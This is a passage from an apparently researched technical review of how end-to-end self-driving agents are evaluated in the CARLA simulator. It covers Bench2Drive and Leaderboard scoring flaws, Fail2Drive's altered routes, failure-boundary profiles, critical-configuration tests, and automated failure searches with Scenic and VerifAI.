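- **TFv6**, its successor, can also use radar and receives three points along the route instead of one.
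- **SimLingo** uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, with a single front camera. It can describe the scene in words.
- **HiP-AD** uses six cameras and predicts coarse and fine points of its path in parallel.
- **ORION** passes six camera views to a language model, whose output guides a separate path planner.
- **PlanT 2.0** is a trained planner and a privileged agent.

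The table adds BLUE, which is a variant of SimLingo, and two more privileged agents: PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written rules, and CaRL, which was trained with reinforcement learning. All scores use the product formula, so they cannot be compared with Leaderboard 2.1 scores. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes, each about 2 km long. The Town 13 routes are the 12.4 km validation routes, and the agents had not trained in that town.

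| Agent | Privileged | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate | Longest6 v2 driving score | Town 13 driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | No | 94.5 | 85.9% | 62 | 3.5 |
| BLUE | No | 90.6 | 76.2% | 36 | – |
| SimLingo | No | 87.7 | 71.2% | 22 | – |
| HiP-AD | No | 86.8 | 69.1% | 7 | – |
| TransFuser++ | No | 84.2 | 67.3% | 23 | 1.1 |
| ORION | No | 75.3 | 51.1% | – | – |
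| PDM-Lite | Yes | 96.6 | 91.2% | 73 | 36.3 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Yes | 92.4 | – | – | – |
| CaRL | Yes | 81.8 | 57.3% | – | – |

The newest Bench2Drive figures for TFv6, SimLingo, ORION, PDM-Lite and CaRL come from *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), for which Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues reran the released agents. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the Bench2Drive figures for BLUE, HiP-AD and TransFuser++, as well as BLUE's Longest6 v2 score. The PlanT 2.0 score comes from Gerstenecker and colleagues, and the other long-route scores come from Nguyen and colleagues. The reruns agree well with the developers' own result for TFv6, but SimLingo's success rate was four points higher than the 67.3% in earlier comparisons. Gaps of a few points between agents therefore mean little without repeated runs.

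Claims of state-of-the-art results also need checking. Ling and colleagues call BLUE's 76.2% success rate a new state of the art, but their main comparison omits TFv6, which had reached 86.8% in its developers' tests several months earlier. TFv6's lidar and radar do not explain the whole gap, since a camera-only version succeeded on 79.5% of routes.

#### Why the same agent scores 95 and 3.5

TFv6's two scores are less contradictory than they look, because the product formula alone can produce a very low score on a long route even if the agent drives no worse there than on short ones. TFv6 fails about 14% of Bench2Drive routes, each of which contains one traffic situation. If it failed at the same rate across the 100 situations on a Town 13 route, and each failure involved one vehicle collision, it would have 14 collisions. Each collision multiplies the score by 0.60, so a completed route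 would score less than 0.1 points. Under version 2.1, the same drive would score 9.3.

The actual score of 3.5 is higher partly because TFv6 completed only 39.7% of the distance on average. TransFuser++ completed 50.2% but scored 1.1 because it committed more infractions. To avoid rewarding an early stop, Nguyen and colleagues also report a score whose penalty depends on infractions per distance. TFv6 still leads on that measure, 4.0 to 2.1. When its training data included Town 13, TFv6 reached 14.7, so unfamiliar surroundings also account for part of the weakness.

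HiP-AD's results are harder to explain with the formula. It scores slightly above TransFuser++ on Bench2Drive but only 7 on Longest6 v2, where TransFuser++ scores 23. Its training data was optimised for Bench2Drive, so its score there may partly reflect preparation for that test.

Short routes can also understate improvements. Nguyen and colleagues trained TransFuser++ on demonstrations from a new privileged driver, LEAD, instead of PDM-Lite. PDM-Lite reacts to road users that the agent's cameras cannot see, so a network that imitates it has to learn to brake for no visible reason. LEAD ignores those road users and leaves larger safety margins. The change added 11.5 points on Longest6 v2 but only 1.4 on Bench2Drive, which has shorter routes.

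#### What the ability scores show

Bench2Drive groups its routes by five driving skills and gives a success rate for each. The following figures are from Ling and colleagues.

| Agent | Merging | Overtaking | Emergency braking | Giving way | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 59% | 58% | 83% | 40% | 82% |
| SimLingo | 54% | 67% | 82% | 50% | 77% |
| HiP-AD | 50% | 84% | 83% | 40% | 72% |
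| ORION | 25% | 71% | 78% | 30% | 69% |

TransFuser++ and HiP-AD have almost equal overall success rates, but HiP-AD is much better at passing obstacles, while TransFuser++ is better at junctions and signals. ORION passes most obstacles but completes only a quarter of the merging routes. Developers can use these differences, which a single average hides, to decide where to look for problems.

The groups differ in size, however. "Giving way" contains only two situation types, or ten routes, so the gap between 40% and 50% is a single route. The groups also overlap, since 13 of the 18 situation types listed under traffic signs count towards merging or emergency braking as well. An agent that fails to brake for a pedestrian while turning can therefore lose marks for traffic signs even if it read every sign correctly.

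### When the benchmark helps the agent drive

A Bench2Drive score can also reflect steering that the agent's network did not produce. Many agents output a planned path, and a separate controller turns it into steering. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined Bench2Drive's default controller, which calculates one steering angle towards a point on the agent's path and another towards the next point on the set route. The controller uses the second angle if it is smaller or if the tracking error is large. In some scenarios it replaced the agent's steering in more than half of all frames. This can correct an agent that drifts out of its lane but can cancel a sharp swerve around an obstacle.

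The researchers turned off this replacement and reran two agents on a ten-route subset. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while the score of VAD, another camera-based agent, stayed at about 52. They also tested a program that ignored every sensor, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the next route point. It scored 48.6. Ten routes are too few to rank agents precisely, but a score near 50 on this subset is no evidence that an agent can perceive its surroundings.

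Only two of the eight agents in the study, UniAD and VAD, use the default controller, so this fault does not affect the scores of TFv6, SimLingo or ORION. A second problem, which may be more widespread, is that the route points Bench2Drive gave UniAD during the test were typically 65 metres ahead, compared with 5 metres in its training data. Closer points raised UniAD's score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3. The researchers did not check whether the other six agents have a similar mismatch.

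Bench2Drive's separate comfort score rewarded cars for standing still. It divided a drive into one-second pieces and counted a piece as comfortable if acceleration, turning and jerk stayed within limits, which a stationary car always meets. The code also mixed up degrees with radians and assumed 10 measurements per second where CARLA records 20, so moving cars nearly always failed. Across the eight agents, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time spent standing still. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the code and divided the drive by distance instead of time, the correlation fell to 0.06.

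### Stop signs and what penalties teach

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) screened 27 publicly available agents from the Leaderboard competition to find one that reacts properly to stop signs, which they needed for an experiment on misleading images. Only SimLingo met all three requirements: stopping completely at a sign, waiting until the junction was clear, and continuing to drive where there was no sign.

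The researchers suggest that the mild penalty for running a stop sign, a score multiplier of 0.80, may have led agents to treat signs as unimportant. They publish no results for individual agents, so it is unclear how the other 26 failed. Some may have rolled slowly past the sign and others ignored it. The researchers' requirement is also stricter than the Leaderboard's, which requires only a near-halt and not a clear junction.

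Running a stop sign takes more points from an agent with a high score. On an otherwise perfect route, it lowers the score by 20 points, about the gap between TFv6 and ORION on Bench2Drive. On a long route where the agent has a score of 6.9, one more stop sign infraction lowers it by only 1.4 points. Version 2.1 weakens the penalty further for agents that commit many infractions. After ten vehicle collisions on a completed route, running a stop sign lowers the score from 12.5 to 12.1. A team with such an agent gains far more by preventing collisions than by teaching it to stop at signs.

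How a penalty could affect an agent's behavior also depends on how the agent is trained. Agents such as TransFuser++ and SimLingo learn by imitating a privileged driver, so their training doesn't involve the Leaderboard's penalties directly. The penalties can still influence the people who write that driver's rules and choose which version of an agent to submit. If an agent is trained by reinforcement learning, its designers can put the penalties into the reward. Testing the researchers' explanation would require developing otherwise identical agents under different stop-sign penalties and comparing how they behave at stop signs.

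Early stopping is better evidence that scoring rules shape agents, because the CARLA team saw competitors adopt the tactic and attributed it to the scoring formula. Jia and colleagues add that heavy penalties in the driving score encourage overcautious driving. Both effects reflect what teams optimise and can occur without an agent understanding the rules of the road.

### What a high score shows and what it cannot

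A high Bench2Drive score shows that an agent can handle many difficult situations of familiar kinds. TFv6 completed 189 of the 220 routes without an infraction, which an agent with poor perception or unstable steering could not do. But agents typically train in the benchmark's towns and on its types of situation, and Gerstenecker and colleagues found that agents succeed less often when a scene contains something unfamiliar.

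The failures are the more useful safety evidence. LEAD, the privileged driver, succeeds on 96.6% of Bench2Drive routes, so a clean run is possible on nearly all of them. Most of TFv6's 31 failures therefore probably come from faults in the agent, not from impossible routes.

The driving score makes such failures look small because it gives partial credit. An agent that hits a pedestrian on one route in ten and drives perfectly on the rest scores 95, the same as an agent whose only error is running one stop sign on every fourth route. The success rate is 90% for the first agent and 75% for the second, so it ranks the agent that hits pedestrians higher. The Leaderboard's result files include counts for each type of infraction, and only these counts show which agent hits pedestrians.

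The score also does not reflect the agent's computing time, because the simulation uses synchronous stepping. In tests by Ling and colleagues, SimLingo ran at 0.72 frames per second, a figure that may include the simulator's own computing time. At 20 steps per simulated second, the simulation therefore ran about 28 times slower than real time.

We also cannot estimate a crash rate from the result. The 220 routes cover only about 33 km of driving, and the designers chose the situations for their difficulty, not for how often drivers meet them.

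## Evidence from scenes changed one factor at a time

A crash on a benchmark route seldom reveals its own cause, because lane width, obstacles and traffic all change from one route to the next. A controlled experiment changes one factor and keeps the road, the traffic and the destination the same. If an agent brakes for a pedestrian but hits a pig that crosses at the same spot, the researcher can reasonably attribute the crash to the change of obstacle.

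CARLA suits this kind of experiment because it can recreate the same street with a different object in it. One research group has used it to compare pairs of scenes, another to vary a measured distance in small steps, and a third to calculate the hardest scene that a careful driver could still handle.

### Fail2Drive's pairs of routes

Gerstenecker and colleagues built the Fail2Drive benchmark from 100 pairs of routes in Town 13. The routes average 219 metres. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation or no special situation. The other has the same road, starting points and traffic, plus an alteration that standard CARLA training data doesn't contain. The benchmark's rules forbid training on the altered scenes.

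The 17 new scenario types fall into four categories. The table shows how much the alterations lowered the results of the four strongest learned agents: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The combined score is the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, so it is zero if an agent succeeds on no route.

| Category | Examples of the alteration | Correct response | Average change in combined score |
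|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant objects | Roadworks beside the lane, a picture of a child on a bus stop | Drive on | −4% |
| Unfamiliar reasons to brake | An animal instead of a pedestrian, a stop sign partly covered by snow | Slow down or stop | −7% |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | A car parked at an odd angle, roadworks without cones | Steer around them | −34% |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | A fully blocked road, pedestrians walking in the lane | Wait, or follow slowly | −54% |

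The agents often braked for things they had never encountered, but they did much worse when the scene required a response that is rare in the usual training data.

The next table gives success rates for all seven learned agents and a rule-based expert. TCP is an older agent with a single front camera.

| Agent | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 (privileged) | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
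| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| ORION | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| Rule-based expert (privileged) | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The learned agents' success rates fell by 22.8% on average in relative terms, from 63% to 48%. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo had the highest success rates on the familiar routes and lost the most on the altered ones. Because PlanT 2.0 is privileged, poor perception can't explain its loss.

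ORION's six-point loss is less certain. Each agent drove every route three times with different random seeds, for a total of 300 runs on each side of the comparison, and the study gives no margins of error. On routes that required steering around an obstacle, ORION and UniAD did better on the altered versions than on the familiar ones, but both had done poorly on the familiar ones.

#### Blocked roads and printed walls

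In one type of scenario, lorries, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the agent has to stop and wait 60 seconds for the obstacle to disappear. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%. TransFuser++'s score fell by 26.7%, the least of the four strongest agents, but the agent still didn't stop reliably. In one crash, its network correctly detected the vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed, so a better detector would not have prevented the crash.

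Another type of scenario puts a large wall across the road. In four of five cases the wall shows a full-size photograph of a road, and in the fifth it is plain brick. The scores of all four agents dropped from about 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its planned path to follow the photographed road and correctly identified a car in the picture.

The photographs may be an unfair test for an agent with one camera, but they don't explain the whole result. A score of 0 means the agents failed at the brick wall too. The printed road also doesn't affect TransFuser++'s lidar readings.

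These comparisons are less tightly controlled than the rest of Fail2Drive because the familiar route in each pair has no obstacle. An agent might fail because the obstacle looks strange, or because it never learned to wait at any obstacle that blocks the road. The crashes into ordinary lorries and vans suggest the second explanation. A third version of the route, with a familiar obstacle that leaves room to pass, would help separate the two.

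#### Objects that trigger a manoeuvre

CARLA's standard roadworks scenarios have a large warning sign and a row of cones. Removing the sign lowered TransFuser++'s combined score from 33 to 0, but SimLingo's only from 76 to 56. Removing the cones and leaving the sign lowered PlanT 2.0's score from 100 to 0. In both cases, an obstacle still blocked the lane. TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 had apparently learned to change lanes in response to particular objects instead of checking whether the lane ahead was free.

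PlanT 2.0 also made the opposite mistake, swerving around a single mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone would normally stand. Each scenario type has only a handful of routes, so the pattern across scenario types is more reliable than any one score.

A change in the score can still mislead researchers who don't look at the drive itself. Covering stop signs with textures raised SimLingo's stop-sign infractions from 6% of scenarios to 33%. SimLingo still stopped, but so far from the line that CARLA recorded an infraction, so the increase doesn't show that it failed to recognise the signs.

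#### What the expert's result proves

The rule-based expert's success rate barely changed, so nearly all of the altered routes are solvable. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the expert's rules to cover the new scenarios, so the result doesn't show that hand-written rules cope better with surprises. The expert also has privileged information that a camera-based agent lacks, so some routes might be impossible for such an agent.

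### Failure-boundary profiles

A pair of routes can show that an agent's behaviour changes between two scenes, but not at what point. To find that point, *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) varies one measured quantity in small steps. Its main example is a corridor between two parked cars, which narrows from 3.64 metres to nothing over 12 steps. Each agent drives every width with three traffic seeds, which makes 36 runs per agent.

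The ego vehicle is 1.84 metres wide. The researchers add 23 centimetres on each side for mirrors and clearance and label any corridor narrower than 2.30 metres as blocked. That gives eight passable widths and four blocked ones.

They then estimate two curves for each agent. Commitment is the probability that the agent attempts the passage at a given width, and competence is the probability that it passes without contact. The failure boundary is the width at which a curve crosses one half. TFv6's boundaries are almost identical, at 2.82 metres for commitment and 2.84 for competence, so it tends to stop attempting the passage at about the width where it can no longer pass without contact. SimLingo attempted every width, even the fully closed one, but passed without contact only at widths of about 3.38 metres or more.

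A single number summarises both kinds of decision:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable runs with a clean pass + share of blocked runs with a stop)

An agent that passes cleanly in 18 of 24 passable runs and stops in 6 of 12 blocked runs scores ½ × (0.75 + 0.50), or about 0.63. An agent that always stops scores 0.50, and one that never stops scores at most 0.50.

#### When contact scores more than stopping

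The following table covers each agent's 12 runs with a blocked corridor. BridgeDrive is a recent agent that plans with a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating images.

| Agent | Stops | Runs with contact | Mean driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 | 12 | 52.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 6 | 44.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 12 | 0 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 1 | 39.2 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 0 | 39.1 |
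| Expert | 12 | 0 | 37.8 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 12 | 36.1 |

SimLingo hit the parked cars every time and had the highest average score, while the expert stopped every time and averaged 14 points less. This can happen because the score is route completion multiplied by a penalty. If the parked cars are 40% of the way along the route, an agent that stops there scores 40, while one that finishes the route with one recorded vehicle collision scores 60. A second collision would reduce that to 36.

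Contact doesn't always improve the score. BridgeDrive also never stopped, yet it had the lowest average score. But in one run with the corridor fully closed, it pushed through and scored 54.5, while TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1 at the same width and with the same traffic seed. BridgeDrive pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres.

The driving score can therefore reward an agent for ramming a parked car, and a developer who uses it to choose between two versions of an agent could pick the more dangerous one. Fail2Drive's blocked roads avoid part of the problem because the obstacle eventually disappears, so an agent that waits can finish the route, but in the corridor an agent gets no credit for stopping correctly.

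#### Decision accuracy in seven agents

Bulat and colleagues also tested left turns across oncoming traffic, varying either the speed or the spacing of the oncoming cars. They measured the actual gaps and compared them with the time the ego vehicle needs to cross, plus a margin of half a second. In 29 cases per agent, the gap was too short, so the right decision was to wait. The expert waited 13 times, TFv6 six times and BridgeDrive three times. The other learned agents never waited.

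Across the corridor and the two kinds of left turn, the expert had a decision accuracy of 0.74, and TFv6, the best learned agent, had 0.60. SimLingo scored 0.28 and BridgeDrive 0.26, well below the score of an agent that never moves. TransFuser++ scored 0.49. It stopped at every blocked corridor but never waited for a gap in traffic, so stopping for parked cars is poor evidence that an agent will yield to moving ones.

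Three runs per setting is a small sample, given how much CARLA's results vary. One scene, run five times with the same seed, ended in two different ways, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The 95% interval for TFv6's commitment boundary is 2.59 to 3.06 metres, so the data can't be used to rank agents whose boundaries are 10 centimetres apart. The intervals for decision accuracy, 0.67 to 0.81 for the expert and 0.53 to 0.68 for TFv6, overlap slightly. This variation is much too small to explain the gap between TFv6 and SimLingo.

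The labels also depend on thresholds the researchers chose. A corridor of 2.07 metres counts as blocked, even though it is wider than the car and PlanT 2.0 drove through it three times without touching anything. To test the effect of these thresholds, Bulat and colleagues relabelled that width as passable and, separately, tried traffic margins from zero to one second. The expert stayed first, with 0.70 to 0.83, and TFv6 stayed second, with 0.58 to 0.64. SimLingo and BridgeDrive stayed last, but the agents in the middle changed places.

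The expert isn't a perfect reference either, because it can fail on solvable routes. In another set of scenes, a vending machine stuck 49 to 68 centimetres into the lane and always left at least 2.32 metres free. The expert hit it in all 36 runs, whereas HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20. A solvability check like Fail2Drive's would have wrongly rejected these scenes, though an expert's success does still show that a route is solvable.

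The same method can show how retraining changes an agent. Bulat and colleagues applied it to a warehouse robot in another simulator, Isaac Sim. After they retrained its whole network on demonstrations, the robot passed cleanly through every gap that was wide enough. But on gaps it had not trained on, it stopped in none of the 15 blocked runs, down from all 15 before retraining, and all 15 ended in contact. Its average decision accuracy still rose from 0.34 to 0.50, which is a reason to report clean passes and stops separately.

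### Critical configuration testing

When testers choose a blocked width by convention, people can still dispute whether a failure was the agent's fault. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, try to settle this before the test begins by calculating scenes that are as difficult as possible but in which every vehicle can still avoid a crash.

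For example, the ego vehicle may want to merge onto a main road. Another car is arriving on that road and has priority, and a stationary car stands beyond the merging point. The ego vehicle starts at exactly the distance it needs to stop before the main road, so it can always wait. It can also merge safely if both of these conditions hold:

- a ≥ uT + B(u)
- f ≥ B(w)

Here a is the arriving car's distance from the merging point and u is its maximum speed. T is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the merging point while accelerating, and w is its speed when it gets there. B gives the distance needed to brake to a stop from a given speed, and f is the distance from the merging point to the stationary car. The critical configuration uses the smallest values of a and f that satisfy both conditions.

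Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, applied the method in CARLA to four agents from the period of Leaderboard 1.0: InterFuser, MILE, LMDrive and Transfuser, the predecessor of TransFuser++. Their measurements for InterFuser at 4 metres per second lead to the following distances:

1. InterFuser needs 1.9 metres to stop, so it starts 1.9 metres before the merging point.
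2. If it accelerates instead, it gets there in about 0.38 seconds, at about 5.1 metres per second.
3. Meanwhile the arriving car, at 5 metres per second, covers 1.9 metres, and it then needs 2.3 metres to stop.
4. The arriving car must therefore be at least 4.2 metres away, and the stationary car at least 2.3 metres beyond the merging point.

The researchers measured each agent's braking distance by moving an obstacle further away until the agent stopped in time. They therefore judged each agent against what it had already managed on an empty road, so an agent that brakes weakly gets more distance to stop.

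#### One agent's verdicts

The researchers varied both distances around the critical values and ran every configuration five times. The table shows the outcomes for MILE, which converts camera images directly into steering and pedal commands. MILE approached the merge at 4 metres per second, and its critical distances were 6.7 metres for the arriving car and 2.6 metres for the stationary one.

| Distance of the arriving car | Stationary car 0 or 2.6 m beyond the merge | Stationary car 40 m or more beyond the merge |
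|---|---|---|
| 0 m | Not tested | Waits safely |
| 5 and 6.7 m | Waits safely | Waits safely |
| 7.5 m | Waits safely | Merges and hits the arriving car |
| 10 to 40 m | Waits safely | Merges safely |

At 7.5 metres, MILE had enough room to stop and, by the calculation, enough to merge. It hit the arriving car in all 65 runs in which the stationary car was at least 40 metres away. The collisions occur somewhere between 6.7 and 10 metres, at most 8% of the 40-metre range tested, so a tester picking distances at random could easily miss them. The researchers found them directly by starting from the calculated limit.

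The method also relies on an assumption that these agents don't meet. Li and colleagues reason that a rational agent that merges safely in one scene will merge safely when it has more room, so success in the critical scenes covers all the easier ones. But InterFuser merged safely when the stationary car was 240 metres beyond the merge, and collided in one of five runs when the car was 280 metres beyond it. The easier scenes therefore still need testing.

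#### Results for four manoeuvres

All four agents had few accidents when merging. Only InterFuser changed lanes, and it had accidents in 119 of 730 tests. MILE and LMDrive couldn't change lanes even on an empty road. At junctions with a yield sign, failures far outnumbered successes. InterFuser, MILE and Transfuser mostly entered while another car was still in the junction. LMDrive often turned right when its route went straight, and sometimes ended up on the pavement.

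InterFuser and MILE got good results at yellow lights by ignoring the signal. In each test, the light turned yellow as the car approached, and both agents usually crossed before cross traffic got a green light. When the researchers tried a red light, both agents drove through it. Transfuser waited at the yellow light every time, which was the right decision because its top speed of 4 metres per second was too low to clear the 20-metre junction in the available five seconds.

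In their 2024 study, the researchers tested four modular driving systems, including Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, in the same configurations. The end-to-end agents had more faults overall, even though they drove at no more than 6.5 metres per second. These results don't cover newer agents such as TFv6.

#### Disagreement with the Leaderboard

Li and colleagues also ran the four end-to-end agents on standard routes, using the Leaderboard 1.0 score. On ten routes in Town 5, InterFuser scored 57.6, Transfuser 49.1, LMDrive 27.1 and MILE 10.0. In the critical configurations, InterFuser and MILE did better overall than the other two, so the two tests differ mainly in how they rank MILE.

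The choice of scenes explains much of this. On the Town 5 routes, MILE ran 1.7 red lights and hit 1.5 pedestrians per kilometre, but the critical configurations contain no pedestrians and start with the light still green. Transfuser's failure to change lanes greatly worsened its results in the critical configurations, though it completed 94% of the distance on the Town 5 routes.

Li and colleagues criticise the Leaderboard for not separating avoidable accidents from unavoidable ones. In five of its ten types of situation, either other road users break the rules or the road and signals are abnormal. Li and colleagues also found that one type includes a car driving at 198 km/h.

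The critical configurations may also be artificial, because the tests start the car within two metres of the junction, where the traffic light may be outside the camera's view. This could explain why InterFuser drove through red lights in the researchers' follow-up test but ran only about one every five kilometres in Town 5. Nobody has checked this, but it would be easy to test by starting the car further back.

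### Causes and the factors nobody varied

Changing one factor in a scene can considerably narrow down the cause of an agent's behavior. For example, when removing a warning sign makes TransFuser++ drive into roadworks, the sign was part of the reason it had steered around them.

But the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Bulat and colleagues built a second corridor with a vending machine on one side and street barriers on the other. SimLingo drove through it cleanly at widths down to 2.44 metres, the narrowest of any agent, although it had needed the widest corridor between the parked cars. HiP-AD was the best camera-based agent between the parked cars and the worst at the barriers. SimLingo's minimum of 3.38 metres therefore applies only to one pair of parked cars on one road.

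An object's appearance can affect whether the agent passes it, even when the available space is constant. In another experiment, 14 different objects each stuck half a metre into the lane and left about 8 metres free. TFv6 passed 12 of them in every run but failed to pass a vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each. With so few runs, this is only a hint, but testing with traffic cones alone would not have revealed any failures.

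Keeping everything else fixed also takes care. Of the 23 objects the researchers considered for that experiment, seven tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road once the physics engine was running. If the researchers had left them in, a collision might have been caused by the scene rather than the driving agent.

These experiments cover only the factors that someone thought to vary. Fail2Drive includes crocodiles and photographs on walls, for example, but it doesn't test how an agent responds to a mattress falling from a lorry. Untested combinations are an even bigger gap. An agent that copes with an animal, darkness and a wet road separately may still hit an animal on a wet road at night. With ten factors that have five possible values each, changing one at a time from a standard scene takes 41 scenes, while testing every combination takes almost 9.8 million.

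## Evidence from automated searches for failures

Nobody can run 9.8 million combinations in CARLA, but a program can choose which few thousand to run. Falsification uses the result of each simulation to decide what to try next:

1. The tester describes a family of scenarios and gives each parameter a range.
2. A sampler picks a value for every parameter, which produces a concrete scenario.
3. CARLA runs the scenario with the agent driving.
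4. A monitor calculates the robustness value, which is negative if the agent broke the rule.
5. The sampler uses this value to choose the next scenario, and the loop continues until time runs out.

The monitor's robustness value distinguishes a pass with 30 centimetres to spare from one with 10 metres to spare, so the sampler can move towards scenarios with smaller margins. If the monitor reported only whether the car crashed, a hundred safe runs would all produce the same result and give the sampler nothing to guide its search.

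### Scenic and VerifAI

The Scenic language handles the first step. It can assign probabilities to the behaviour of road users as well as to the layout of the scene (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020, *Scenic*). VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) introduced, runs the rest of the loop.

One of its example programs reconstructs a collision in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017. A driver turning left hit a self-driving car, and neither could see the other because of two lanes of stopped traffic. In words, the main lines of the program are:

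- Put the ego vehicle at a random point on the centre line of its lane.
- Put another car at a random point on the centre line of the left-turn lane.
- Pick a random spot in the lane of stopped traffic.
- Put a car there, shifted by up to half a metre to either side.
- Put one more car 5 to 8 metres behind it.

The user can also add requirements, and Scenic discards any scene that violates them. Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred attempts to find a valid scene, which took a few seconds, while simulating the scene can take a minute or more.

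Dreossi and colleagues used the Webots simulator instead of CARLA. In another of their experiments, a car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle while VerifAI varied positions, colours and speeds. The search showed that the car's vision network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

### Two rounds of cross-entropy sampling

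Some of VerifAI's samplers ignore earlier results, including uniform random sampling and Halton sampling, which spreads its points evenly over the parameter ranges. Cross-entropy sampling uses earlier results by dividing each parameter's range into buckets and sampling more often from the buckets that produced the worst runs.

In this example with invented numbers, a pedestrian steps out in front of a car travelling at 30 km/h. The pedestrian is 10 to 30 metres from the car and walks at 1 to 3 metres per second. Each range is split into four buckets, each with a starting probability of 25%.

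In round one, the sampler runs 20 scenarios and selects the five with the lowest robustness values. Three have a distance of 10 to 15 metres, and two of 15 to 20 metres. The sampler then sets each distance bucket's new probability to the average of its old probability and its share of the five worst runs. For the 10 to 15 metre bucket, this is the average of 25% and 60%, or 42.5%. Round two repeats the process with the new probabilities, and four of its five worst runs fall into the same bucket.

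| Bucket | At the start | Worst runs in round one | After round one | Worst runs in round two | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 25% | 3 | 42.5% | 4 | 61.3% |
| 15–20 m | 25% | 2 | 32.5% | 1 | 26.3% |
| 20–25 m | 25% | 0 | 12.5% | 0 | 6.3% |
| 25–30 m | 25% | 0 | 12.5% | 0 | 6.3% |
| 1–1.5 m/s | 25% | 0 | 12.5% | 0 | 6.3% |
| 1.5–2 m/s | 25% | 1 | 22.5% | 0 | 11.3% |
| 2–2.5 m/s | 25% | 3 | 42.5% | 4 | 61.3% |
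| 2.5–3 m/s | 25% | 1 | 22.5% | 1 | 21.3% |

After two rounds, the chance that a new scenario combines the nearest distance with a speed of 2 to 2.5 metres per second has risen from 6% to 38%. But the chance that 20 runs include at least one pedestrian from the slowest and most distant buckets has fallen from 72% to 8%, so the search would probably miss a separate fault involving slow, distant pedestrians.

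To reduce this problem, Viswanadha and colleagues added a sampler that gives each bucket a score:

Q = m + √(2 ln t / n)

Here m is the share of the bucket's runs that failed, n is the number of runs in the bucket, and t is the number of runs overall. The sampler picks the bucket with the highest score. Suppose that after 100 runs, one bucket has 20 failures in 40 runs and another has no failures in 5 runs. The first scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98 and the second 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the sampler tries the less-tested bucket next. In CARLA, this method found slightly fewer but more varied failures than cross-entropy sampling.

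### The right-turn study

Fremont and colleagues used Scenic and VerifAI to test a right turn at a junction in CARLA. As the ego vehicle approaches, its light turns green, but a car on the crossing road runs the red light. The specification required the two cars to stay more than 5 metres apart.

The agent was an example program supplied with CARLA. It had a planner and a controller but no perception, so the results do not show how well a camera-based agent would notice the other car.

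The researchers varied the junction, the crossing car's speed (5 to 12 metres per second) and how far apart the cars were when the light changed. They ran 2,000 scenarios in each of two towns. The agent violated the specification in about 21% of runs in Town 5 and 17% in Town 3.

The distance at which the light changed had the largest effect, with most failures at 15 to 25 metres. However, the study reports sampling this distance only between 10 and 20 metres, so at least one of these ranges must be wrong or refer to something else. The broad pattern appeared in both towns, which makes it more credible than the exact limits.

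The failure rate also depended on the junction, and was highest where the roads had four lanes and the turn had a radius of about 6.5 metres. When the researchers tested such junctions again, both cars often merged into the same lane at the same moment. An engineer can act on that finding, whereas a failure rate of 21% depends on the chosen speeds and distances.

### Parallel search with ranked objectives

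Simulation takes most of the time in a search, so Viswanadha and colleagues ran five simulations at once. Across seven CARLA scenarios, they completed 2.7 to 5.0 times as many runs in 30 minutes.

They also searched for violations of several rules at once. The ego vehicle approached a junction along with five other cars, and a separate rule for each car required the ego vehicle to stay at least 5 metres from it. A rulebook ranked the five rules. The sampler used this ranking to keep the worst combinations of violations found so far, and it favoured the buckets that had produced them.

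With a ranking, the parallel search found a scenario that violated all five rules, and a non-parallel search found one that violated four. Without a ranking, the parallel search found scenarios that violated at most four rules, and the non-parallel search at most three. Cross-entropy sampling found no failures when the researchers combined the rules into one objective that counted as violated only if all five rules were violated. Keeping the rules separate let the search build on a scenario that violated two or three.

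### Genetic search, fuzzing and adversarial traffic

A genetic algorithm treats each scenario as a list of numbers. It keeps the scenarios with the closest calls, combines numbers from pairs of them, and changes a few values at random. *ISS-Scenario* (Li, Qin and Widdershoven, 2024) compared this method with random sampling on two end-to-end agents, TCP and InterFuser. In four kinds of scenario, it varied the starting distance, the distance at which another road user began to move, and that road user's speed. The genetic algorithm found many more collisions than random sampling. *ISS-Scenario* also concludes that the agents are less safe at night, but it reports keeping all other parameters constant, so that conclusion needs a separate comparison.

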